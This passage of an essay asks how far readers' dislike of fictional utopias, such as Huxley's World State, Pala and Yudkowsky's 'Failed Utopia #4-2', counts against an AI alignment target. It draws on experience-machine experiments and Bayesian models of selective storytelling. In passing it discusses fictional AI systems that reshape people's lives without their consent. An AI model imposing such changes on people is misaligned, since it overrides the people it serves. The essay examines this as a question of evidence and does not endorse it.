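Kass had made the same comparison. He admitted that Prozac wasn't yet soma and that music television wasn't quite the "feelies", Huxley's films with physical sensations, but he found the similarities disquieting. Blackford replied that Huxley had designed his society to be as pleasant and trouble-free as possible, so real improvements in our own society will naturally make it look more like his. By Kass's method, anaesthetics would count as a step towards the World State.

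Blackford conceded that Huxley's people are emotionally flattened, and that this would be terrible even if they never noticed. He cited John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into it. Blackford also accepted that a government could pass laws to prevent such a society if they were really necessary. But he wanted evidence that emotions were getting shallower, or a mechanism by which cloning would make them so, and found neither.

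He also pointed out that allowing something doesn't make it universal. In the late 1960s and 1970s, enthusiasts for sexual liberation and illicit drugs expected to change everyone's lives, but by the 1980s many couples had gone back to more traditional arrangements. This is only one case, and a safe drug that reliably made people happy might spread much further than free love did.

Some conservatives doubted the forecast for a different reason. Lawler, a political theorist who wrote about *Beyond Therapy* in the journal *The New Atlantis*, saw no reason to fear that we could produce Huxley's world. He thought technological attempts to make people feel at home in the world had mainly made them feel more homeless, and that relying on pills for happiness would do the same. If he is right, nobody will face Kass's choice between misery and squalid happiness, because squalid happiness isn't possible.

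### Pearce's better paradise

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, so people often cite *Brave New World* against him. In his reply, *Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering* (1998), he argues that Huxley gave his happy society features that were bound to put readers off. Pearce thinks Huxley meant the novel to distress its readers, even though it describes a world without distress.

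Pearce starts with the drug soma, which gives people a dull, escapist pleasure that wears off. Bernard Marx, an Alpha whose party has collapsed in humiliation, takes four tablets, smiles in his sleep and wakes up as miserable as before. The Savage's mother takes so much that it kills her. Pearce would rather change the brain's ordinary chemistry, by genetic engineering or better drugs, so that people are happy while wide awake and busy.

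Pearce also thinks the World State is stagnant because its rulers want it to be, and that happiness has little to do with it. Raising the activity of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, should make people want to do more, and he expects a happier population to be more varied and adventurous. This prediction has some support, since depression tends to drain people's energy and interest. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that misery drives achievement and contentment stops it.

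Pearce argues that the World State does a poor job of making people happy. Bernard is chronically discontented, Helmholtz is frustrated, and the director of the hatchery is publicly humiliated. Near the end, crowds come for the fun of watching the Savage whip himself. Pearce describes a state built around control, which forbids families and love affairs because they might compete for its citizens' loyalty. A world without suffering wouldn't need any of this, nor would it need castes or dozens of identical twins.

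Pearce can answer the objection that engineered happiness would be ugly by describing a paradise with friendship, science and great art. He doubts that artists need inner torment to produce such art. The objections about freedom and truth are harder to answer by describing a better paradise.

Pearce can answer part of the objection about freedom. Nobody in his paradise needs to condition babies or ban books, and he expects people to have something like volume controls for their own minds. But he also says that the taste of paradise will be addictive once people have chosen what they like. If so, their staying is little evidence that it is good. Huxley's Epsilons are happy with their lives too, because the state made them that way. A fairer test would be whether people could go back to their old moods for a while, compare them with the new ones and decide again.

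McCormick, in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, makes the more practical complaint that Pearce describes what technology could do and ignores who would get it. He thinks genetic engineering will go to those who can afford it. Abolishing suffering may not in itself lead to Huxley's castes, but charging a high price for the treatment could create something like them.

The objection about truth is the hardest for Pearce to answer. He has a partial answer in his other writing, which is that people in paradise would still have better and worse moods, all of them pleasant. Their feelings could then go up and down with events, and bad news would still register as bad. That addresses the Council's fear of moods that have nothing to do with life, but not its claim that some things ought to hurt. Someone who feels slightly less wonderful than usual after their child dies has noticed the loss, but most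 parents wouldn't recognise that response as love.

Pearce could say that this reaction is a prejudice left over from a world in which grief was unavoidable. He argues that the case against scientifically engineered bliss rests on obscure metaphysics and doubtful ethics. He may be right, but then he is disputing a value many people hold, and he can't attribute the disagreement to Huxley's storytelling.

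Pearce also suggests that we could heighten our sense of reality, which comes in degrees even though reality itself doesn't. This makes the problem worse, because people in his paradise might feel more in touch with the world than we do, whether or not they were. If their happiness were false, they might never find out, whereas Bernard finds out every morning that his was.

### The option Huxley left out

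In the 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that the novel's "most serious defect" was that the Savage has only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive one in an Indian village that is hardly less strange. When he wrote the book, he had found it amusing that people were free only to choose between two kinds of madness. He also admitted that, for dramatic effect, he had made the Savage talk more rationally than his upbringing would allow. Pearce later made the same criticism, calling the Savage an implausibly articulate vehicle for Huxley's sympathies.

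Huxley said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles from the World State, with a decentralised economy and co-operative politics. The exiles would use science to serve people instead of adapting people to science. The Savage would get to know them before he saw London.

Kass's essay says of *Brave New World* that "in purely literary terms, even the author found it seriously flawed". But Huxley also saw a philosophical flaw. He wrote that a third alternative would have given the story a completeness it lacked, and Kass's argument depends on there being no such alternative. Kass presented the choice between human misery and squalid happiness as Huxley's suggestion, more than fifty years after Huxley had said there was another possibility.

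Huxley's second thoughts are no better as evidence about the world than the novel itself, but he knew why he gave it only two options. He chose them partly because the idea amused him, so a reader who concludes from the book that there are only two is relying on Huxley's taste in 1931.

Although Huxley regretted leaving this option out, he still thought a society that put happiness first had its priorities wrong. The exiles would live by what he called a "Higher Utilitarianism", in which the greatest happiness comes second to humanity's "Final End", the kind of direct knowledge of ultimate reality that mystics describe.

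Huxley finally wrote about a society of this kind in *Island* (1962), his last novel. Will Farnaby, a cynical journalist, is shipwrecked on Pala, whose people have spent more than a century combining Buddhism with Western science. They use many of the World State's techniques. Teachers use hypnosis, doctors give capsules to children who seem likely to become delinquents, and many couples use donated sperm to have cleverer children. Children who are tired of their parents can move in with one of about twenty other families.

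Huxley gave similar tools to two societies with different aims, the World State in *Brave New World* and Pala in *Island*. Readers who hated the tools in the first book are supposed to like them in the second, and many do. This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in this literature. Those readers were probably reacting to the castes, the compulsion and the shallowness of *Brave New World*, as Pearce suspected. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Huxley also made the Palanese kind and thoughtful.

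Pala has its own drug, the moksha-medicine, named after a Sanskrit word for liberation. People take it occasionally, with guidance, to see the world more clearly, whereas the World State's citizens take soma every day to avoid seeing it. One Palanese doctor calls it "the reality revealer", but allows that the visions may come from nothing outside the brain and says they can still transform a person's life. Pearce could say the same about his own paradise, and a reader who thinks hallucinations reveal nothing has as much reason to object to Pala's drug as to that paradise.

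People still suffer on Huxley's Pala. The doctor's wife is dying of cancer, and his daughter-in-law is grieving for her husband, who died in a climbing fall. The Palanese help one another bear illness and loss, and nobody tries to remove the capacity for grief. Pearce would presumably regard Pala as a great improvement that does not go far enough.

Pala also doesn't last, because on the final pages a neighbouring dictator invades with the help of its young heir, who wants oil money and modern weapons. Huxley had at last described the third alternative in detail, giving it what the World State lacks but not the World State's stability.

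## Why readers also reject utopias meant sincerely

Readers who hate the World State may be reacting to Huxley's castes and censors, but they may also dislike reading about any fully planned society. Many authors have described worlds they hoped people would want to live in, and readers have often disliked those too. If people dislike most invented worlds, their dislike of the world in a near-miss story is weaker evidence against the goal its machine pursued.

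### What several hundred people thought of paradise

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the online service Positly to ask several hundred people how much they liked various utopias. He took some of the descriptions from existing writing and wrote others himself. No utopia averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. He also attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies, where people seemed to find his poll goofy, and he conceded that they might be right.

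People were much more enthusiastic about single improvements. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher.

The most popular complete utopia was about freedom. Its people can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. They can buy or sell anything and choose their children's education, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. Karnofsky compares it to the last part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which people form whatever communities they like and leave the ones they don't. He hadn't expected it to win, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written about government did very badly.

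Karnofsky also stipulated in the winning description that everyone "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled" and has strong friendships, but its average rating was still below 4. Some respondents may not have believed him. Anyone who thinks that a society where everything is for sale will leave some people destitute has a reason to mark it down. They would disagree with the people who gave it a 5 about how societies work, but might want the same things from life.

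The survey better supports the claim that sincere utopias rarely win wide enthusiasm than the claim that they usually repel people, because an average below 4 doesn't show that people recoiled. If half the respondents gave a utopia 4 and half gave it 3, it would average 3.5 without horrifying anyone. It would also average 3.5 if half gave it 5 and half gave it 2, but then a large minority might refuse to live there.

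The sample is another limitation, since a left-leaning online panel doesn't represent humanity. *Preferences for the long-term future*, a research proposal from 2019, said that work on this question had typically used small samples that differed greatly from the general population. It suggested testing different framings and arguments on the same question to see how easily people's preferences change. Karnofsky's respondents also read short descriptions, which gave them no hero to sympathise with and little time to get used to the world described.

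Simple arithmetic may explain part of the gap between whole utopias and single improvements. If a utopia has ten features, and 95 per cent of people like each one independently of the others, only about 60 per cent will like all ten. A reader who would welcome nine of them may still reject the whole world because of the tenth. This can happen without any special dislike of utopias, and it must affect near-miss stories too, since a novelist has to decide far more than ten things. A LessWrong commenter replying to icely in *icely s shortform* says that there is no concrete utopia everyone today likes, but doesn't see why that should stop an author from trying to write one.

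### Boredom

Karnofsky thinks that utopias put people off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His best example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner sincerely recommended a community run on behavioural science. Its members work four hours a day, choose their jobs, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement on most people's lives. But when he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and somebody half-heartedly playing tennis and wondering what it's all for. When he learns that the community raises children communally and makes it taboo to thank anyone, it starts to remind him of *Brave New World*.

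George Orwell complained about the dullness of utopias in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published under a pseudonym in December 1943. He thought that people could describe happiness only by contrast. He found the Cratchits' Christmas dinner in Dickens convincing because the family is poor and Christmas comes once a year. In his view, everyone who had tried to describe permanent happiness had failed, including H. G. Wells, William Morris and the Christian writers who made hell vivid but heaven vague. He compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood rather than aim directly at happiness.

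Yudkowsky took up Orwell's complaint in "Serious Stories" (2009). Fiction writers learn to make their characters suffer, because readers lose interest in people whose plans work. Yet hardly anybody would choose to live through the events of most great novels. A world can therefore be a good place to live but a bad setting for a story, and a reader bored by a utopian novel may have learned only that its world is a bad setting. Yudkowsky didn't think this solved the problem, since a life in which nothing is ever at stake might be missing something even for the person living it.

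Robin Hanson, whom Karnofsky quotes at length in *Utopia links*, has a less flattering explanation. Hanson thinks that people praise peace, comfort and fraternity because it makes them look good, but that their allegiance to such a world is "paper thin". He thinks they really want to rise above other people and need conflicts to do it. On this view, readers find peace dull because it deprives them of fights they expect to win. That would be a fact about what they want, but few critics of happiness would like to base an argument on it.

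A good world could probably satisfy some of this appetite. When people asked Karnofsky what to watch to get a sense of utopia, he suggested *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, in which people compete, fall out and make up without facing hunger or violence. He admitted that seeing these programmes as utopias takes some mental gymnastics. But millions of people enjoy them, so even television with low stakes doesn't have to be boring.

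Boredom explains the failure of sincere utopias better than it explains the reaction to "Failed Utopia #4-2". Stephen Grass has just lost his family, and his story isn't dull. Yudkowsky could hold his readers' attention because he was describing a catastrophe, whereas Skinner had to fill a novel with people showing visitors round. A reader who puts down *Walden Two* out of boredom and one who is horrified by Stephen's Mars have both rejected an invented world, but their reactions shouldn't be counted as the same.

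### One life for everyone

Any particular way of life appeals to only a small fraction of people. An author who describes daily life in a utopia has to choose one, and readers tend to assume that everyone there must live that way. Karnofsky thinks this may be why so many utopias feel totalitarian, including those whose authors never mention force.

He illustrates the difference with sex. Many people now treat it about as casually as the characters in *Brave New World* do, which would have alarmed Huxley's first readers. But people who want to be monogamous mostly still can be, and Karnofsky thinks the changes have done more good than harm. A change that sounds dreadful when everyone has to make it may be harmless or even good when only some people do.

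Karnofsky tried to design a utopia in which each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without things like disease, hunger and racism, and another to constant pleasure. The other two lead to worlds of ambitious art, games and science, and in one of them, people have also learned to suffer much less from failure and jealousy. Citizens choose a door and a procedure for changing their minds. For example, they can arrange to forget the waiting room and find themselves back in it after ten years, free to choose again. Karnofsky found this arrangement somewhat satisfying, though none of the four worlds satisfied him by itself.

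It's hard to imagine living in the waiting room. Karnofsky regards this as a paradox that anyone describing a utopia will face. An author can emphasise choice and leave readers with nothing to picture, or describe a particular way of life and make it sound compulsory.

Anyone judging an alignment target by a fictional utopia has to ask whether the utopia's uniformity comes from the target or from the difficulty of describing many lives at once. People enjoy different things, so a machine designed to make them happy would have good reason to give them different lives. CelestAI does this by building each person a part of Equestria that suits them. A reader who finds the sorting by sex in "Failed Utopia #4-2" regimented is reacting partly to a plan that few people's tastes would justify.

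### Strangeness

The third cause also affects worlds that really are better. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. The past also shocks us. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and people in the sixteenth century set fire to cats for entertainment. Since our world would shock people from the past, Yudkowsky expects a successful future to shock us because it is better.

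Karnofsky similarly guesses that a description of today's world would sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived a thousand years ago, or even fifty. He thinks somebody who lived through those years one step at a time might be fine with it. Readers of a novel can't go through those steps, so they have to judge a finished world all at once, like Franklin in Yudkowsky's example.

Yudkowsky got used to one strange world, the future he had designed to shock himself. As he worked on it, he began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea, and that personal competition, which he used to condemn, might be a legitimate motive. His first reaction may have been a prejudice that wore off, or he may have talked himself into these new views. He worried about how seductive the place had become.

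He was careful not to argue that a future is good because it is shocking. Most possible changes make things worse, so most shocking futures are bad, and he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that our failure to describe or imagine a perfect society is very little evidence about how good a society could be. He worries more that the utopias people describe are too small and familiar. He cites Nick Bostrom's comparison to apes who consider whether to evolve into humans and list unlimited bananas among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas, but they could not have listed music or mathematics.

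This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from dreary utopias that no wonderful future is possible, but it is less useful for defending a particular target. People who can't imagine the best futures might wrongly reject one of them, but they might just as easily approve of a future that leaves out something they would miss. A failure of imagination also doesn't explain why a reader objects to Stephen's separation from his daughter, since Yudkowsky included it in the story.

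### Sometimes the readers are right

All three causes assume that something gets in the way of a fair judgement. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* offers the simpler explanation that so many utopias since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian because their designers were wrong. Plato wanted to censor the poets and take the rulers' children from their parents at birth. A reader's objection to this isn't a failure of imagination. The essay adds that people in every generation have been confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious.

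We therefore can't use the history of failed utopias to work out how often readers reject good worlds. For that, we'd need to take a set of worlds we already knew to be good and count how many of them readers disliked. Plato and Skinner give us a mix of good ideas, bad ideas and bad novels. If we treat every rejection of a sincere utopia as a false alarm, we'll overestimate how often readers reject good worlds.

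According to the essay, our more enlightened descendants will probably find our own utopias abhorrent. This fits awkwardly with the Franklin example. We conclude that Franklin is wrong to be horrified by our world, and that Plato was wrong about his utopia because it horrifies us. In both cases we trust whoever came later. That may be reasonable, since later people have seen how things turned out, but someone reading about the far future always comes earlier. By the same rule, we should trust that reader's horror less than the opinions of people who might one day live there.

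### The experience machine

Psychologists and philosophers have run controlled experiments on one imaginary life of bliss, the experience machine from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In his scenario, neuroscientists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You won't know that you're in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick thought that people would refuse, and that their refusal showed that, besides having experiences, they wanted to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

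Philosophers mostly agree with him. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports a 2020 survey with 1,785 respondents. Of those who answered this question, about 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse the experience machine more because they want to keep the life they have than because they value reality. To test this, he asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that, because of a mix-up, they have been living in an experience machine. They can stay and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives. One group learned nothing else about those lives. Another read that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

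Dan Weijers (2014) first gave students a version of Nozick's offer. He then tried to remove any attachment to the status quo by asking about a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences happened in the machine. The stranger now has to stay in one or the other, and the students were asked which would be best for him, ignoring the effect on anyone else.

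Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with two pills that leave people in their own lives. One produces pleasant experiences and the other improves overall functioning.

| Experiment | Starting point | Offer | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Real life | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Real life | Experience machine | 29% |
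| Hindriks and Douven | Real life | Experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Real life | Pill for better functioning | 89% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine | Stay, or leave for an unknown life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine | Stay, or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine | Stay, or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger, half in each | Machine for the rest of his life | 55% |

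De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are just because they are that way. Economists had already found it in more ordinary choices. In a 1991 study, researchers surveyed two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a reliable supply and one with frequent power cuts. Both groups chose from the same list of combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred what they already had, and only about 6 per cent of either group preferred what the other had. Differences in taste can't easily account for this, because people who prefer cheaper, less reliable power are unlikely to have all moved to the same area.

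In the most striking of De Brigard's three results, half the participants chose to stay in the machine even though leaving meant a real life in Monaco with a great deal of money. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, almost everyone should have chosen to leave.

Not all of this has to be bias. The students who stayed may have been thinking of the parents and friends they would lose by leaving, even if those people were part of a computer program. They would also be swapping a life they cared about for that of a rich artist they had never met. It's reasonable to be attached to particular people and projects, so someone can prefer their own life to a better one without making a mistake. The same is true of Stephen Grass, who wants Helen back because she is Helen, however well the machine has chosen her replacement.

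Weijers's question about a stranger avoids this problem, because the students had nothing of their own to lose. The share choosing reality fell from 84 per cent in Nozick's version to 45 per cent in the stranger version. Weijers changed several things at once, so the difference may not be due to status quo bias alone. People may be more willing to prescribe pleasant illusions to a stranger than to accept them. He also told the students to ignore family and friends, which people find hard to do when the family is their own.

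He also asked the students for their reasons. Many who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the description had ruled out, such as the chance that it would break down, so they were rejecting a less reliable machine than the one described. Readers of "Three Worlds Collide" do the same when they assume that humans without pain would go mad.

Far more people would take a pill than get into a tank, perhaps because tanks and electrodes are creepy. But someone who takes a pill also stays at home and keeps seeing the same people, so the experiment can't show how much it matters that the pill is less strange and how much that it is less disruptive. The popularity of the second pill makes Nozick's view look better, since nearly nine in ten people accepted a large change to themselves when it was meant to help them live their lives.

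These experiments don't refute the experience machine argument, although defenders of happiness sometimes cite them as if they did. The 45 per cent who chose reality for the stranger did so although nearly all his best experiences had come from the machine, and more than half of De Brigard's students left for a life they knew nothing about. Curiosity may explain some of those departures, but if people cared only about how their lives felt, these numbers should be close to zero. The experiments suggest that many people value reality, but that Nozick's original question makes this preference look much more common than it is.

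### What this does to recoil from a single story

Near-miss stories nearly always frame the question as Nozick did. The characters start with lives much like the reader's, and something powerful offers or imposes a replacement. Nobody has written the reverse of "Three Worlds Collide", a story in which people who have never known pain or heartbreak meet aliens who want them to have some. Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test is a way of asking the question from that side. Judging by the experiments, asking it that way could change many readers' minds.

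Nobody knows how often readers reject good worlds, and we can't work it out from Karnofsky's averages or the history of failed utopias. Responses to the experience machine are the closest evidence, but they concern only one device, and most came from people reading a paragraph in a classroom or on a screen. Still, the rate is clearly not close to zero. Anyone who argues straight from "readers hated this world" to "its target is wrong" is assuming that it is. How much weight the reaction deserves depends on how much more often readers reject bad worlds than good ones.

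Readers can partly judge how much their dislike of a fictional future counts against it by looking at their specific objections. Someone who finds the Superhappies' future bland, too uniform, or just weird would probably say the same about *Walden Two* or the most generous future anyone could honestly describe. Because these complaints are so common, they are weak evidence against any particular future.

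More specific complaints are better evidence, but they can be reactions to details of the story that have little to do with the machine's goal. Some readers object that "Failed Utopia #4-2" takes away a man's daughter. Hardly anyone makes that complaint about a sincere utopia, so it reflects more than a general dislike of utopias, but Yudkowsky added the detail and the machine's goal doesn't explain it. Stephen's complaint that nobody asked him is harder to dismiss, because the machine's design does explain why it acts without consent. Readers don't make this objection to every invented world, since the members of Skinner's community chose to join and Karnofsky's citizens choose their own doors.

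## How far a selected story should move a reader, and how far stories do

Nobody has measured how often readers recoil from good targets or from bad ones, but invented figures can show how much a single recoil should shift a reader's belief. Suppose a story about some target T repels a reader with probability 0.9 if T is bad and 0.3 if T is fine. The second figure is as high as 0.3 because people tend to dislike almost any invented world.

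The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Recoiling has probability 0.9 if T is bad and 0.3 if T is fine, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A reader who starts out thinking that T is as likely to be bad as fine has odds of one to one. Recoiling multiplies those odds by 3, so the reader should now be 75 per cent sure that T is bad. Not recoiling has probability 0.1 if T is bad and 0.7 if T is fine, so a reader who doesn't recoil should lower the odds to one to seven, which is a 12.5 per cent probability that T is bad.

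This result depends heavily on the 0.3. If readers recoiled from 60 per cent of stories about good targets instead of 30 per cent, the ratio would be 1.5, and the same recoil would raise the reader's confidence only to 60 per cent.

### Discarded drafts

These calculations assume that the author wrote one story and published it however it turned out. Suppose the author wants to warn people against T, writes several independent drafts, shows them to a friend who shares the reader's tastes, and publishes one that repels the friend. With n drafts, the chance that at least one repels the friend is 1 − 0.1<sup>n</sup> if T is bad and 1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup> if T is fine. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second.

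| Independent drafts | Chance that at least one repels if T is bad | Same chance if T is fine | Likelihood ratio | Probability that T is bad, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 66% | 1.52 | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

An author with ten drafts will almost certainly find a repellent one even if nothing is wrong with T, so a reader who recoils from it has learned almost nothing about T. The reader should treat that story differently from one by someone who wrote only one draft, even if the two texts are identical.

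A writer can reject a dozen premises before typing anything. People who cite stories also select them. Someone arguing against optimising for happiness can choose from every dystopia with contented citizens published since 1932, so the story they cite may be the most repellent of dozens, even if no author discarded a premise or draft.

Selection makes a reader's liking for a fictional world more informative. If an author has picked the most repellent of several drafts and a reader still likes the world, the reader would presumably have liked the worlds in the other drafts too. Some readers defended Stephen Grass's Mars even though the author was trying to make it look like a failure. This gives them more reason to think well of the place than if a neutral author had described it.

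### Failed attempts to make a target attractive

Suppose the author favours T and wants readers to love the world it produces, but writes ten drafts and all of them repel. Assuming the drafts are independent, the chance of this is about 35 per cent if T is bad and about six in a million if T is fine. The likelihood ratio is 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, which would take a reader from even odds to 99.998 per cent confidence that T is bad.

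Nobody should be that confident, because real drafts aren't independent. The same person writes them all, with the same blind spots, and usually builds each one on the last. The same friend reads them all, and may dislike any utopia. If the first draft was dreary because the author can't write about contented people, the tenth probably will be too.

A small chance that the drafts share a fault greatly lowers the ratio. Suppose there is one chance in ten that this author can't make any world attractive, and keep the overall chance of recoil from a single draft at 0.9 for a bad target and 0.3 for a good one. The ratio for ten failures then drops from about 59,000 to about 3.8, little more than the 3 for a single failure. It can't exceed 10 however many drafts fail, because there is always at least one chance in ten that the author would have failed every time with a good target.

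Failures by unconnected authors would be stronger evidence, because those authors are less likely to share a fault. But they would still share an audience, and readers who find every planned society creepy would reject all their attempts. Selection also has less effect when the drafts are similar. An author choosing among ten nearly identical drafts has little more choice than an author with one, so the ratio stays closer to 3 than to 1.03.

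A story's exact figures don't matter, since they are invented, but the author's aim and discarded drafts can matter as much as the text. B. F. Skinner wanted people to like *Walden Two*. If a reader recoils equally from Skinner's community and Huxley's World State, the recoil should count more against Skinner's, because Huxley was trying to provoke it.

### What a biased speaker can teach a listener

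In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks what to make of a speaker who tells only the truth but chooses which truths to tell. In one example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided what to report.

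The calculations support this. If the speaker chose those three flips in advance, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If the speaker's rule was to name any three heads whenever there were at least three, it is 59 per cent. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

The coin really did land heads on those flips, but the events in "Three Worlds Collide" never happened, so the reader's only real observation is their own reaction. An author who selects scenes is like a barrister choosing which questions to ask a witness, with the reader as the witness. Those reactions can be sincere and still give a lopsided picture of what the reader thinks.

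Yudkowsky also warned against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who already know the best case for their own side gain no new evidence for it by hearing an opponent, and they still have to take account of the opponent's points. A philosopher who has defended happiness for twenty years can't dismiss Stephen Grass's complaint about consent because Yudkowsky chose to write it. Someone new to the subject has more reason to be careful, because they have heard only one side.

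In the comments below the essay, Yudkowsky added that a listener's estimate should rise as a biased speaker makes good points, then drop sharply when the speaker stops, because stopping shows that the speaker has no more. Similarly, if a near-miss story could horrify readers with what the target itself entails, its author would have less need to add a lost daughter or a weeping captive. Such details suggest that the target alone wasn't horrifying enough, but only weakly, because authors also add them for drama or in haste.

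### When silence gives the game away

Economists have studied selective reporting formally. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't lie about them, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the salesman reveals everything.

This happens because the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back. A salesman with a mediocre result does better to show it than to let the buyer assume it is terrible. Once every such salesman has shown his result, only the terrible ones are still hidden, so hiding them no longer misleads the buyer.

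Milgrom then supposes that the buyer can take in only a few of the results. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but learns less than from the full set of results. The calculation with n drafts is a crude version of this, in which an author has n results and the reader sees one.

Both versions assume that the buyer knows how many pieces of data there are. Milgrom mentions the case in which the buyer can't check this, but doesn't explore it. This is the usual case for fiction, since readers don't usually know how many drafts an author wrote. They can only average over the possibilities, so a reader who thinks one draft and ten drafts are equally likely should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 60 per cent.

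*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses a speaker who has many true anecdotes but can tell only one. Unlike the salesman, this speaker is closer to a well-meaning novelist, and wants the listener to act on the truth but to lean slightly further in one direction than the listener would choose. Even a small difference in preference leads the speaker to choose an extreme anecdote, although one close to the truth is almost certainly available.

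A rational listener knows that the speaker selects anecdotes and corrects for it, so the selection doesn't shift the listener's beliefs on average. But extreme anecdotes are erratic, so even after the correction, the listener has only an imprecise idea of the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a listener may do better with a like-minded speaker who knows very little than with an expert who has different preferences, because the expert has more extreme anecdotes to choose from. By analogy, a reader could learn more about T from a clumsy story by an author with a single idea than from a brilliant one by an author who has thought of a hundred.

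The result depends on the listener knowing both the speaker's bias and the number of anecdotes. It also changes if the speaker can make a binding promise about how to choose an anecdote. The speaker then does best by promising to tell the most representative one, and the difference in preferences stops mattering. A newspaper with a reputation to protect can come close to such a promise. A novelist could announce that the next story will show the most typical result of pursuing T, but the story would probably be duller, and readers couldn't check the claim.

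### Persuading someone who knows the design

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the persuader less room to hide information and find that the persuader still has a great deal of influence. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge will convict anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run but must report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

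The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. That is 60 per cent of defendants, of whom exactly half are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

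An author could in principle do the same. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that T is bad, and will oppose T if that chance reaches 50 per cent. A story that always repels the reader when T is bad, and three times in seven when T is fine, would turn them against T 60 per cent of the time without deceiving them.

The prosecutor can't make the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt, averaged over all the possible results, differ from what it was at the start. The same rule holds for the invented figures for T. A reader who starts at even odds has a 60 per cent chance of recoiling and ending up at 75 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance of ending up at 12.5 per cent, which averages to 50 per cent. So a reader who is sure, before opening a book, that it will leave them more hostile to T whatever happens in it should not treat that change as evidence.

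The anonymous reader of "Three Worlds Collide" took a shift towards Yudkowsky's views as a sign of manipulation. The shift alone doesn't show manipulation, since good evidence changes minds too. It would be more suspicious if no possible reaction to the story could have led the reader to agree with Yudkowsky less.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows how the investigation was designed and that the prosecutor can't hide the result. They suggest clinical trials as a real example, because major journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Fiction has no such register, so readers of near-miss stories usually have less protection than the judge.

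### What happens to readers' beliefs about facts

All these models describe people who correct perfectly for selection. Psychologists have tested how stories affect actual readers, mostly with claims of fact. In 1991, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice showed that readers of a story about a student's kidnapping seemed to absorb unrelated claims in it, including false ones, such as the claim that mental illness is contagious.

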